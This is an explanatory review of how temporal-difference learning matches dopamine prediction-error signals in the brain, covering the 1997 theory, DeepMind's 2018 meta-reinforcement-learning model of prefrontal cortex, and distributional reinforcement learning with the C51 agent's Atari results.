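# Deep reinforcement learning agents and the brain's reward circuits: what the matches show about learning and about values

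## Reward, value and dopamine: the theory in place by 1997

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward signal that marks the result as good or bad, and adjusts what it does next time. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning in animals for more than a century, and computer scientists have built it into machines since the 1950s. Deep reinforcement learning agents are more recent. They are multi-layer artificial neural networks that learn from reward to choose actions, for instance in video games. Animals do the same kind of learning with brain circuits centred on dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that release the chemical dopamine.

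The modern comparison between reinforcement learning algorithms and the brain's reward circuits dates from the 1990s. In its best-known statement, *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, the neurophysiologist Schultz and the theorists Dayan and Montague (1997) argued that brief changes in the firing of monkeys' dopamine neurons follow a quantity that computer scientists already used in their learning algorithms. Researchers have since reported further matches, some of them with deep networks, and have disagreed about what the matches mean. Did brains and algorithms arrive at the same methods independently? If a brain and an agent learn from reward in similar ways, does that tell us anything about what either comes to value? Discussing these questions requires some vocabulary.

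### Reward, value and policy

Reward is the signal that a learning system treats as good or bad, whether it comes from outside or is computed inside the system. Mathematically, it is a number assigned to each moment, such as 1 for a drop of juice, −1 for a shock, and 0 at most other times. The reward function is the rule that determines which events count as reward and how much. An engineer who trains an agent on a video game writes this rule, often by counting each point scored as reward. In animals, evolution shaped the rule, and it changes with the animal's state, so the same piece of apple counts for more before a meal than after one.

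Value here means the future reward that an agent has learned to predict from a situation or an action, which is narrower than its everyday meaning. Niv (2009) gives money as a prime example in *Reinforcement learning in the brain*. People can't eat banknotes, but they will work for them because banknotes reliably lead to food and shelter. Unlike reward, which the reward function fixes in advance, value is learned from experience and can be wrong.

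A policy is the rule by which a system picks an action in each situation. Learning a good one is hard because the results of an action may come late. A rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze may pass several more junctions before it reaches a dead end, and any of its turns could have been the mistake. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The rat can get around it by learning the value of each junction, meaning how much food it usually leads to. It can then recognize a bad turn by the drop in value at the next junction, long before it reaches the dead end.

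That drop is a reward prediction error, the central quantity in what follows. The error is the reward received, plus the future reward now expected, minus the reward the system had previously predicted. It is positive when things go better than predicted, negative when they go worse, and zero when they go as predicted.

### The circuit

Dopamine neurons lie mainly in two neighbouring midbrain regions, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. They fire at a low steady rate, broken by bursts and pauses that last a fraction of a second. Their fibres spread widely, so a burst reaches many regions at about the same time. Their main target is the striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex. Schultz and colleagues describe dopamine fibres there as ending on the same tiny spines as fibres from the cortex.

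The cortical fibre carries information about the current situation, and the dopamine fibre carries information about whether things have just turned out better or worse than predicted. If the connection between cortex and striatum changes strength when the two signals coincide, it can come to store how good that situation usually is. Niv cites physiological evidence that changes at these connections depend on dopamine, and many researchers think learned values are stored there.

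Most cells in the striatum carry one of two main types of dopamine receptor, D1 or D2. In the standard account, a burst of dopamine strengthens the cortical inputs to D1 cells, whose activity promotes actions, and a pause strengthens the inputs to D2 cells, whose activity holds actions back. An action therefore becomes more likely after a pleasant surprise and less likely after a disappointment. The division is not strict, since both kinds of cell become active when an animal starts to move.

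The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also receives dopamine. Its activity represents recent choices, recent rewards and the state of the task, and Schultz and colleagues noted that dopamine strongly affects its capacity to keep information in mind. In the theory of the 1990s, the cortex had a small role. It supplied the signals used to make predictions, and learning happened where dopamine changed the connections between neurons.

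### From animal conditioning to an algorithm

The idea that error drives learning came from experiments on conditioning, which Ivan Pavlov made famous with dogs that salivated at a sound played before food. Early theorists supposed that an animal links two events when they occur close together often enough, but in the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin showed that this was wrong. He trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then added a second cue alongside it and kept delivering the same outcome. The rats learned almost nothing about the second cue, although it came just before the outcome every time. Psychologists call this effect blocking.

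In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the lesson into a formula. In the notation used here, each cue has a strength V, which changes after every trial:

V(new) = V(old) + a·d, where d = r − (the sum of V over all cues present)

Here r is the worth of the outcome, d is the prediction error, and a is a learning rate between 0 and 1 that sets how far each error moves the prediction. If a = 0.5 and r = 1, the prediction V for a light that precedes food starts at 0 and rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, in smaller steps as the error shrinks. If a tone is added once V is close to 1, the summed prediction is already about 1, d is about 0, and the tone's own prediction stays near 0, which is blocking. The formula also yielded a prediction that nobody had yet tested, and experiments confirmed it. If a light and a tone are trained separately until each predicts one portion of food, and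 are then presented together with one portion, the summed prediction is 2 and d is −1, so both cues should lose strength even though the animal still gets fed. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) traced the formula's use into verbal learning, social psychology and colour aftereffects.

Niv names two weaknesses in the formula. First, it cannot explain second-order conditioning, in which an animal that has learned that a tone predicts juice then learns that a light predicts the tone, and begins to respond to the light. The formula allows learning only from an outcome such as juice, and the tone is not an outcome. Second, it treats a whole trial as a single event, so it cannot represent whether the cue came one second or ten seconds before the food.

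Richard Sutton, who had studied psychology as an undergraduate, and his doctoral adviser Andrew Barto, a computer scientist, spent much of the 1980s on these problems. In *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, Sutton and Barto (1987) argued that their model handled timing within a trial better than Rescorla and Wagner's did. The model uses temporal-difference learning, which updates each prediction from the next one without waiting for the final outcome.

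It starts from a more ambitious definition of value. The value of the present moment is the sum of all future rewards that the system can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

V(now) = expected value of [r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step later than the next counts for 0.9 of its size, and two steps later for 0.81. A learner that took this definition literally would have to wait for every future reward before it could correct its prediction. But everything after the first term is γ times the value of the next moment, so for correct predictions:

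V(now) = expected value of [r + γ·V(next)]

Any gap between the two sides is an error, and the learner can compute it one step later:

d = r + γ·V(next) − V(now)

The update rule is still V(now) = V(now) + a·d, but the error d now includes the term γ·V(next), so a predicted reward can drive learning. Once a tone predicts juice, a light that precedes the tone gains value much as it would if it preceded juice. The rule therefore produces second-order conditioning.

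This algorithm came from both psychology and engineering. Schultz and colleagues wrote that it was "originally inspired by behavioral data on how animals actually learn predictions". In engineering, Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 already adjusted its evaluation of one board position from its evaluation of the next, and researchers in optimal control arrived at similar rules from the mathematics of planning. Sutton and Barto also pointed out that Widrow and Hoff had described Rescorla and Wagner's psychological rule first, as a way of training artificial networks. Anyone who later found the algorithm in the brain was therefore finding something partly based on animal behaviour, though recordings from dopamine neurons played no part in its design.

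### A light, a wait and a drop of juice

As an example of the rule, suppose a light comes on and, after a short wait, a monkey gets a drop of juice worth 1. Here a = 0.5, γ = 0.9, and every value starts at 0. The light comes at unpredictable times, so the value of the moments before it is kept at 0.

On the first trial, the error is zero at the light and during the wait. The juice arrives unpredicted and gives d = 1 − 0 = 1, which raises the value of the wait to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from light to wait brings no juice, but the wait now has a value of 0.5, so d = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. This raises the value of the light to 0.225. The juice is now half predicted, so its error is 0.5, and the value of the wait rises to 0.75. On the third trial, the light already has value, so its sudden appearance produces an error of 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.20. The table shows the calculation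 for later trials.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error as the wait begins | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| After many trials | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained, then juice withheld | 0.81 | 0 | −1.00 |

The error first occurs when the juice arrives, and with learning it moves to the light. There it settles at 0.81, because the light comes two discounted steps before the reward. If the juice then fails to come, the error at the moment it was due is 0 − 1 = −1.

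Whether the error moves back gradually through the wait depends on how the learner represents time, here as a chain of separate moments with a value for each. Niv notes that with other representations the error takes a different route but still ends up at the cue, with none at the reward.

The error d can also improve the policy. In an actor-critic system, one component, the critic, learns values, and another, the actor, chooses actions. Both learn from d. The actor becomes more likely to repeat an action that leads to a positive error and less likely to repeat one that leads to a negative error. It can learn without waiting for the final outcome, because the error at each step indicates whether prospects have improved. Another method, Q-learning, learns a value for each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest value. The game-playing deep Q-network later used this method.

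### The monkey recordings and the papers of 1996 and 1997

Before the 1990s, the leading view was that dopamine is the brain's reward signal, and good evidence linked the two in some way. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's effects. Rats will press a bar for electrical stimulation of dopamine pathways, often choosing it over food or sex. Drugs that block dopamine receptors slow a rat's learning to press a bar for food.

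Recordings from single neurons in Wolfram Schultz's laboratory did not fit this view. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) summarised them and proposed an explanation in *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning* ("mesencephalic" means "of the midbrain"). In one experiment, a monkey reached into a covered box for a piece of apple on the end of a wire. When it reached of its own accord, dopamine neurons burst as its fingers met the food, but not when it moved its arm or touched the bare wire. More than 80% of the recorded neurons behaved this way. When the box's door opened as a signal for the food, 77% burst at the opening and did not respond to the food itself.

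In another experiment, a light cued the monkey to move its hand to a lever, and juice followed half a second after the press. Early in training, the neurons burst at the juice. Once the monkey had learned the task, they burst at the light, and the juice no longer changed their firing significantly. If the neurons simply signaled reward, they should still have responded to the juice.

Two further tasks from the laboratory are more informative because they separate whether a signal predicts reward from whether it is unexpected. Each used an instruction light and then a trigger light that signalled the monkey to act. After training, the neurons did not respond to the trigger when it always followed the instruction by exactly one second, but they did when the delay varied at random between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds. The trigger came before juice in both tasks, but the monkey could predict its timing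 only when the delay was fixed.

Montague and colleagues proposed that all of this is what a prediction error would look like. In their model, cells across the cortex feed into a small group of dopamine neurons, whose output is the reward plus the change in the summed prediction from the previous moment. That output adjusts the strength of the cortical connections. Firing above the steady rate represents a positive error, and firing below it a negative one. In the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *From Conditioning Monkeys to Drug Addiction* (2013), Montague recalled that the work was rejected seven times before its publication in 1996.

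The 1997 paper presented the recordings and the algorithm together for a wide readership. Three panels from one neuron showed a burst after unpredicted juice, a burst after the cue but no response to the predicted juice, and a pause when the predicted juice failed to come. The pause was the most striking because it came more than a second after the cue, with nothing in between to trigger it. Depending on the experiment, 55 to 80% of dopamine neurons responded in these ways. Schultz and colleagues also cited new recordings in which juice that came half a second early or late activated the neurons again.

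The authors knew the main recordings before they built the explanation, so the fit was partly retrospective. But they also made predictions, for instance that with two cues in sequence the burst would move to the earlier one, and that leaving out the later cue would then cause a pause. They acknowledged the model's weakest point. To time the pause, each cue had to start a chain of internal signals, one for every later moment, each with its own adjustable weight. How the brain keeps such a record was almost entirely unknown.

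Later tests were stricter. If a neuron's prediction follows the update rule, it is an average of past rewards with fading weights. With a = 0.5, the last reward counts for a half, the one before for a quarter, and the one before that for an eighth. Hannah Bayer and Paul Glimcher fitted the responses of monkey neurons to the history of rewards and, as Niv reports, found this kind of weighting. Responses to a cue also grew with the size and probability of the reward and shrank with the delay before it. The fit is less exact for negative errors. Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005) pointed out in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* that dopamine neurons fire so little at rest that they have far more room to signal a positive error than a negative one.

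This evidence is all correlational. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues tested causation with Kamin's blocking design. They used light to activate genetically modified dopamine neurons in rats while the animals received a reward they already predicted. The rats then learned about the added cue, which blocking should have prevented. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, count this as confirmation of a key prediction and describe the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors as probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience.

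### Three kinds of match

The experiments establish that the brain and the agent update their predictions by the same learning rule. Two other claims sound similar but need separate evidence.

A match in representation means that the agent's internal activity predicts or resembles the brain's. Two systems could share the temporal-difference rule and still represent the world in unrelated ways, one by the colours on a screen and the other by the objects in a scene. The papers of the 1990s could not test for a match in representation because they used representations designed by hand. Deep networks learn their own representations, so comparing them with the brain made such a test possible.

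Brain and agent match in what they value if they treat the same outcomes as worth pursuing. The 1997 theory does not address whether they do, because it starts from a measure of reward and does not explain it. Schultz and colleagues list access to such a measure as the first of four things a brain would need in order to use a prediction error. If r is changed so that salt water counts as 1 and juice as −1, the same equations will produce an animal that seeks salt water, with a burst at the cue and a pause when the salt water does not come. For engineered systems, Schultz and colleagues wrote, "design goals" take the place of natural rewards and punishments.

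The single number d has a related limit. It indicates that something was better than predicted, but not what it was. Schultz and colleagues warned that an agent with only this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

### What a single average left out

Because the theory has one value, an average of expected reward, and one error, two sets of later findings caused it particular trouble.

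Under the original learning rule, a value changes only when the animal experiences the situation and its outcome. Dudhabhate and Costa collect results that conflict with this rule. When experimenters devalue one particular food, the dopamine response to it drops immediately. Dopamine neurons also respond when one reward replaces another of about the same size, even though the average is unchanged and the error should be zero. Dopamine even contributes to learning links between neutral events without any reward. Findings like these suggest that the signal depends on knowledge of what leads to what, which researchers call a model of the task. Dudhabhate and Costa think that extensions of the theory can explain some of the results, while others may require a different framework.

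The other is that dopamine neurons differ from one another. Schultz and colleagues described the responses as "relatively homogeneous", and if the neurons all shared a single prediction, every one should switch from a pause to a burst at the same size of reward. In mice, this reversal point varies from cell to cell by more than noise would explain, according to *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, 2020). Neurons that project to different parts of the brain also have different activity patterns, many of which look nothing like a prediction error. The textbook pattern is clearest in cells that run from the ventral tegmental area to the lower part of the striatum.

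## 2016 to 2018: a network that learns to learn, as a model of the prefrontal cortex

Some dopamine responses depend on knowledge of how a task works, which an animal can't get by averaging past rewards for each situation separately. One proposal about where that knowledge comes from grew out of a practical problem, the slow learning of deep reinforcement learning agents. In *RL^2*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) compared published figures for Atari video games, where an agent needed nearly 40 days of continuous play to master a game that a human player had mastered in two hours. They put most of the gap down to people's prior knowledge, since the agent starts each game with none.

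Two groups published the same remedy in November 2016: Duan and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind in London. The DeepMind paper, *Learning to reinforcement learn*, called it deep meta-reinforcement learning. Both groups used an ordinary, slow learning algorithm to train a network on many related tasks until the network had acquired a faster one of its own.

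### Learning with frozen weights

The network has to be recurrent, meaning that its activity at one moment feeds back into it at the next, so that its response to the present can depend on what happened earlier. Its weights are the strengths of the connections between its units. Training runs as follows:

1. The researchers define a family of related tasks and draw one at random. They reset the network's activity and leave its weights alone.
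2. At every step, the network receives its current observation, its last action and the reward that followed. It outputs a probability for each possible action and an estimate of future reward.
3. A standard actor-critic algorithm uses reward prediction errors to change the weights slightly, in the direction that raises total reward. Then a new task begins.
4. After thousands of tasks, the researchers freeze the weights and give the network new tasks from the same family.

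Once the weights are frozen, the training algorithm can no longer change the network. Any improvement during a new task must come from the network's activity, which changes with every action and reward.

It does get better, because training maximises the total reward r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T over a whole task, averaged over the family. The best action differs from task to task, so no fixed habit earns much. To do well, the network has to use the first steps of each task to find out which task it is in. The weights come to hold a learning procedure, and the activity holds what that procedure has found out so far. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes the method as slow learning in the weights and fast adaptation in the activity of the same network.

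Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues had trained recurrent networks in a similar way in 2001, as Wang and colleagues acknowledged. But Hochreiter's networks received the correct answer to the previous question at each step. A reward gives a network much less information, since it indicates how well an action turned out but not how well the other actions would have.

### Two slot machines

The simplest test is the two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines ("arms") that pay out at unknown rates. A good player tries both and then settles on the better one. Wang and colleagues used a version in which each arm paid 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise, and they drew a new pair of probabilities at random for each game of 100 pulls. The network trained on 20,000 games and then played 300 new ones with its weights frozen.

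The usual score is regret, the reward a player loses by not always choosing the better arm:

regret = sum over all pulls of (payout rate of the better arm − payout rate of the arm chosen)

If the arms give rewards at rates of 0.75 and 0.25, each pull of the poorer arm adds 0.5 to the regret, so six such pulls give a regret of 3. The network had less regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed algorithms for such problems, and more than the Gittins index, the optimal method here. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's inputs, it performed at chance. These results are for well-tuned networks, since the published curves average the best five of 100 training configurations.

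Duan and colleagues tried larger problems. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, their network earned 83.5 on average and an approximate Gittins index earned 82.8. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the index earned 463.7. The same kind of network matched the index when it was trained to copy the index's choices, so the shortfall came from the slow algorithm that trained the network, not from a lack of capacity.

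Wang's group got a more interesting result when it trained networks on linked arms, whose payoff rates always added up to 1. Suppose that every rate is equally likely at the start and the first pull, on the left arm, pays out. The best estimate for the left arm rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the arms are independent, the estimate for the right arm stays at 1/2, but if they are linked, it drops to 1/3, even though the player has never pulled it. Standard algorithms ignore this information. The networks learned to use it, and on linked arms they did about as well as the Gittins index and better than networks trained on independent arms. They did worse than those networks on independent arms, because they had learned to rely on a link that was no longer there.

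Another game had eleven arms and only five pulls. Nine arms paid 1, one paid 5, and the last paid between 0.1 and 1, with the exact amount indicating which arm paid 5. On the first pull, that last arm had the lowest average payoff, 0.55 against 1.4 for any other. But a player who started with it could collect 5 on each of the remaining four pulls, for an average total of 20.55. The trained network did this, although nothing in its training algorithm specified giving up immediate reward to gain information.

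### Two learning systems in one brain

By this time, neuroscientists were puzzled that the prefrontal cortex also seemed to learn from reward. Tsutsui, Grabenhorst and colleagues (2016), in *A dynamic code for economic object valuation in prefrontal cortex neurons*, recorded 205 neurons in two monkeys that chose between two pictures for a liquid reward. The monkeys had to judge from recent outcomes how likely each picture was to bring a reward, because nothing on the screen showed it. The activity of 119 neurons (58%) varied with the value of the pictures, in some cases before the pictures appeared. Other prefrontal cells kept a record of recent choices and rewards. Together, these signals provide what a complete reinforcement learning algorithm needs, and such an algorithm seemed to run in the cells' activity, while dopamine drove learning at the synapses.

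Many researchers explained the two systems by a division of labour, in which dopamine served model-free learning and the prefrontal cortex served model-based learning. A model-free learner, such as one that uses temporal-difference learning, becomes more likely to repeat an action that led to reward, without representing why it did. A model-based learner learns what leads to what and works out an action's value at the moment of choice by looking ahead. If a bridge on the way to work closes, a model-based driver takes another route the same morning, while a model-free driver has to reach the barrier a few times before changing route.

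The two-step task separates the two kinds of learning. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, gave it to 17 people for 201 trials each. Each trial began with a choice between two options, A and B. Option A led to one coloured screen, say green, 70% of the time and to a blue one otherwise. Option B did the reverse. On the second screen, the person chose again for a chance to win money, with odds that drifted slowly over the session.

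The revealing trials are those in which an unusual transition ends in a win. Suppose someone picks A, lands on blue, and wins. A model-free learner credits A and so tends to pick it again. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) sets out the standard formulation, in which the temporal-difference rule updates a stored value for each action, and a memory trace of the first choice lets the later reward raise the value of A as well.

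A model-based learner credits the win to the blue screen. If the estimated value of blue rises by 0.2, then A, which leads there 30% of the time, gains 0.06, and B, which leads there 70% of the time, gains 0.14. The learner therefore tends to switch to B, which it did not choose on the winning trial.

People did some of both. Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two learners to each person's choices and found median weights of 61% model-free and 39% model-based. They also scanned the participants' brains and found that prediction errors in the striatum reflected both kinds of prediction. People whose choices were more model-based also had more model-based striatal signals. This is evidence against the idea that dopamine belongs to a separate model-free system, because prediction errors from such a system should not have depended on the rules that linked the options to the screens.

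### The proposal of 2018

The DeepMind group proposed a solution in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018). In their account, the dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex as a slow training algorithm trains a recurrent network, and the prefrontal cortex becomes a learning system itself.

Wang and colleagues base their argument on three premises from earlier research. First, the prefrontal cortex forms a recurrent network with the striatum, the structures around it and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. This network receives perceptual information along with recent actions and rewards, and it outputs actions and estimates of value. Second, according to the standard theory of dopamine, prediction errors adjust the network's synapses, including those in the striatum, by a model-free rule. Third, animals encounter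 a long series of related tasks rather than learning one in isolation.

All three were already known, but Wang and colleagues pointed out that together they are the conditions under which meta-reinforcement learning appears. In their theory, dopamine still signals a prediction error, but its main role is now to shape the prefrontal network slowly, over many tasks. Most of the quick learning within a task happens in prefrontal activity.

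To test the idea, they trained a small recurrent network on versions of six published experiments and compared the results with the animal or human data. In most of the simulations, the network's core was 48 LSTM ("long short-term memory") units, which keep their contents from step to step unless learned gates change them. They always froze the weights during the test.

### Choice history and changing odds

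The first simulation used the task from Tsutsui's monkey experiment. A reward, once assigned to a picture, stayed there until the monkey chose it, so a picture became more likely to hold a reward the longer it went unchosen. With a base probability of 0.1, the chance of a reward after four trials without a choice is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. Choosing the poorer option now and then therefore earns more reward, and monkeys divide their choices between the options roughly in proportion to the rewards they get from each. The trained network did the same, even for base probabilities that Wang and colleagues had left out of its training. Individual units encoded the last action, the last reward and the current value of the choice, as the prefrontal neurons did.

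This begins to look like a match in representation as well as in the learning rule, but the match in representation is weak, because any system that solves this task has to keep a record of recent choices and rewards. Finding one in both the network and the cortex is therefore little evidence of how either is organised.

The second simulation examined how fast the network learns. Timothy Behrens and colleagues had reported in 2007 that people update their estimates in larger steps when the odds in a two-choice task keep changing than when they are stable, and that activity in the dorsal cingulate, part of the prefrontal cortex, tracks this volatility. In the simulated task, the odds stayed fixed for 100 trials and flipped every 25 trials for another 100, in either order. The network, like the human participants, learned faster in the volatile half. Activity in about 37% of its units tracked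 the volatility.

Wang and colleagues set the training rate, which governs how far each error moves the weights, at 0.00005 in this simulation. The learning rates they estimated from the network's choices were orders of magnitude larger, which they presented as proof that the learned algorithm can differ sharply from the one that produced it. The conclusion is sound, but the two rates measure different things. The training rate scales changes in connection strengths, while the estimated rate is the fraction by which a prediction moves towards the latest outcome. Better evidence is that the network still adjusted how fast it learned when its weights were frozen, which made the training rate effectively zero.

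### Dopamine signals that reflect the rules of a task

The third simulation addressed one of the findings that conflicted with the standard theory. In an experiment by Ethan Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, monkeys looked at a target on the left or right of a screen. Only one side earned them juice, and from time to time the sides swapped without warning. As soon as a monkey found that one side had changed, its dopamine neurons responded differently to the other side too, before the monkey had tried it. A learner that stores a separate value for each target can't do this, because it updates a target's value only after trying that target.

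The network could infer the swap. Its activity settled into one of two patterns, corresponding to "left is rewarded" and "right is rewarded", and one surprising outcome switched it between them. The prediction error is calculated from the network's own estimate of value, which already accounted for the swap, so the error did too. The match with real dopamine neurons was only partial, because they responded less strongly to a change that the monkey had inferred than to one it had experienced, and the simulated errors didn't reproduce that difference. Wang and colleagues pointed out that recordings from the lateral habenula, a region that can suppress dopamine neurons, resembled the simulated errors more closely.

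For the fourth simulation, Wang and colleagues used a version of the two-step task that Kevin Miller and colleagues had designed for rats. The usual transition happened 80% of the time, and one second-stage state gave a reward with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.1, until the probabilities swapped. Rats behave largely as model-based learners in this task, and so did the network, although a model-free algorithm had trained it. Wang and colleagues then compared the network's prediction errors with those of an explicit planning algorithm and a standard model-free one. The planning algorithm's errors accounted for most of the variation in the network's errors (r² = 0.89). After they removed the overlap between the two algorithms' errors, the remaining model-free errors explained almost none of that variation (r² of about 0.0000006).

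In this respect, the network was more model-based than people are. Daw's volunteers relied on both kinds of learning and had a mixed signal in the striatum. Wang and colleagues noted that their network showed no such mixture.

It is also uncertain whether the network plans at all. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had shown with simulations that model-free strategies can look model-based in this task. A habit learner that treats "blue was rewarded last time" as part of its current situation can learn to choose B in that situation without looking ahead. In 2016 the DeepMind group suspected that their own network worked in a similar way. The 2018 analysis traced how choices depended on the previous five trials. In Miller's rats the pattern ruled out one such model-free strategy, and the network's choices showed a similar pattern. This still does not show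 that the network, or the rat, imagines the consequences of its choices.

### Harlow's monkeys

The oldest of the six experiments popularized the phrase "learning to learn". In the 1940s, the psychologist Harry Harlow showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered a piece of food. The same pair came back for six trials, with the left and right positions shuffled, and then two new objects replaced it. At first the monkeys learned slowly which object to choose. After a few hundred pairs, they picked the right object from the second trial on, whether or not their first choice had uncovered the food.

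Wang and colleagues rebuilt the test on a simulated screen of 84 by 84 pixels. The network, now with 256 recurrent units and an image-processing front end, moved its gaze left or right to select one of two photographs, for a reward of 1 or −1. They tested it on photographs it had not seen in training. Like Harlow's monkeys, networks that mastered the task guessed on the first trial and chose almost perfectly afterwards. To rule out a simpler strategy, they also trained the model on a variant in which the unrewarded photograph changed on every trial, and it did equally well.

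Only 14 of the 50 networks reached top performance, and the published learning curve averages those 14. The networks also trained for far longer than Harlow's monkeys, with about 100,000 blocks of trials on each of 32 parallel copies of the task. Some of the extra training was unavoidable because the networks had to learn to see and to keep their gaze on the screen, which monkeys can already do. But the simulation reproduces the monkeys' final performance much better than their speed of learning.

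### Dopamine as an input

A network of this kind needs information about the reward it has just received. Wang and colleagues had supplied the reward directly, but any signal that accompanies reward would do, such as the taste of juice or dopamine itself. In the sixth simulation, the part of the network that chose actions received the prediction error in place of the reward. A dopamine burst would then both change synapses slowly and immediately signal to the prefrontal network that things had gone better than predicted.

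Wang and colleagues tested the network on an experiment by Colin Stopper and colleagues, in which rats chose between a lever with a small, certain reward and one with a large, uncertain reward. Blocking dopamine activity when a lever gave a reward made the rats like that lever less. Triggering dopamine release when the risky lever gave nothing made them like it more. In the simulation, the safe option gave a reward of 1, and the risky one gave 4 with a probability of either 0.125 or 0.5, for an average of 0.5 or 2. Wang and colleagues imitated the blocking by subtracting 4 from the error signal after a risky win and 1 after a safe one. They imitated the stimulation by adding 1 after a risky loss. The network's preferences shifted much as the rats' had.

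The standard explanation of Stopper's result is that the false signal changed the strength of connections. In the simulation, however, no connection could change. The false signal gave the network wrong information about what had just happened, and the network responded as it would have if that information were correct. So when experimenters alter dopamine and an animal's choices shift within the session, the shift alone doesn't show that any synapse has changed.

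### What the model leaves out, and what it predicts

All six simulations reproduce existing findings, which Wang and colleagues chose because each illustrated an aspect of the theory. They collected no new data from animals or people. They state that they aimed only to reproduce robust qualitative effects, and they did not adjust any settings to improve the fit to measurements. This protects the model from overfitting but leaves unknown how closely it could match real learning curves.

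Nearly all of the simulations treat the prefrontal cortex as a single, uniform network, although researchers had found neural counterparts of choice matching and model-based learning in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and of volatility in the cingulate. The model does not explain why these signals appear in different regions. It also replaces the loops through the striatum and thalamus with one set of fully connected units. The gates in those units resemble the way the striatum is thought to control what enters the prefrontal cortex, but this is not independent confirmation, because LSTM networks inspired that theory of the striatum. The gates may not be necessary. Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, had already used reward to train recurrent networks that captured behaviour and neural recordings from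 well-known animal experiments. Wang and colleagues described these as more generic networks without LSTM gates, and in their view meta-reinforcement learning needs only recurrence.

The theory makes predictions that experiments could disprove. If dopamine builds model-based behaviour by training the prefrontal network, disrupting brief dopamine signals while an animal first learns a task like the two-step task should interfere with how that behaviour develops. If dopamine neurons get their knowledge of a task's rules from the prefrontal network's estimates of value, damaging or silencing the prefrontal cortex, or the parts of the striatum connected to it, should remove that knowledge from the dopamine signal. The trained network's activity should also help predict the activity of neurons in animals performing the same tasks, which is a stricter test than finding the same variables in both.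 Experimenters have since tested parts of the theory in animals.

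## 2017 to 2020: learning a whole distribution of rewards, and the mouse dopamine test

The prefrontal model of 2018 still calculated one prediction error at each step, as the theory of 1997 did. By then, other researchers at DeepMind had found that game-playing agents learn better when they predict the whole distribution of future rewards, not only the average. If dopamine neurons work in a similar way, the same reward should make some of them burst and others pause.

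### From an average to a distribution

Suppose one slot machine always pays 5 and another pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. Both pay 5 on average, so ordinary temporal-difference learning gives them the same value. Distributional reinforcement learning distinguishes them because it learns the whole distribution of possible future rewards. The mathematics goes back to the 1970s, but researchers had mostly used it for special purposes, such as building agents that avoid risk. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) argued that the distribution should be central to reinforcement learning.

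The equation for value needs only a small change:

Z(now) has the same distribution as r + γ·Z(next)

Z is the total discounted future reward on a single run, and its average over many runs is the value V. Z varies because of chance in the game and in the agent's choices. Its spread doesn't measure how little the agent knows about the game.

Bellemare and his co-authors gave a new output layer to the deep Q-network (DQN), which normally estimates one value per action from the screen image. For each action, the new layer gives a probability for each of 51 possible totals, spaced evenly from −10 to 10. This is the categorical version, and the agent's name is C51. An update runs as follows:

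1. The agent acts, receives a reward and sees the next screen. It looks up the network's distribution for the best next action, meaning the one with the highest average.
2. It multiplies each of the 51 totals by γ and adds the reward.
3. The new totals usually fall between the fixed ones, so it splits the probability of each between its two nearest neighbours, with more going to the closer one.
4. It adjusts the network's weights so that the probabilities predicted for the action it took move towards this result.

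Suppose γ is 0.9, the reward is 1, and the network assigned a probability of 0.2 to a total of 4. The new total is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. This is halfway between the nearest fixed totals, 4.4 and 4.8, so each receives a probability of 0.1.

The quantile version followed in 2018. It fixes the probabilities and learns the matching reward totals, such as the total that future reward will fall below three times out of four.

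Learning a distribution is less stable than learning an average. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a categorical algorithm trained on samples converges. But the 2017 paper had shown that when an agent is also improving its policy, the average converges but the distribution may not. If two actions have the same average but different spreads, the agent can switch between them indefinitely, changing the distribution each time.

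### Gains on Atari, and where they come from

Bellemare and colleagues tested C51 on 57 Atari games, with scores as percentages of a human baseline. C51's median score was 178%, against 79% for the original DQN, and it beat DQN on 50 of the games. Its mean was 701%, against 228%, but its score of 5,199% on Atlantis alone accounts for about 91 points of that mean. They first published a mean of 1,010%, then corrected it because they had let Atlantis run past the usual limit of 30 minutes. The correction didn't change the median, which is the safer figure.

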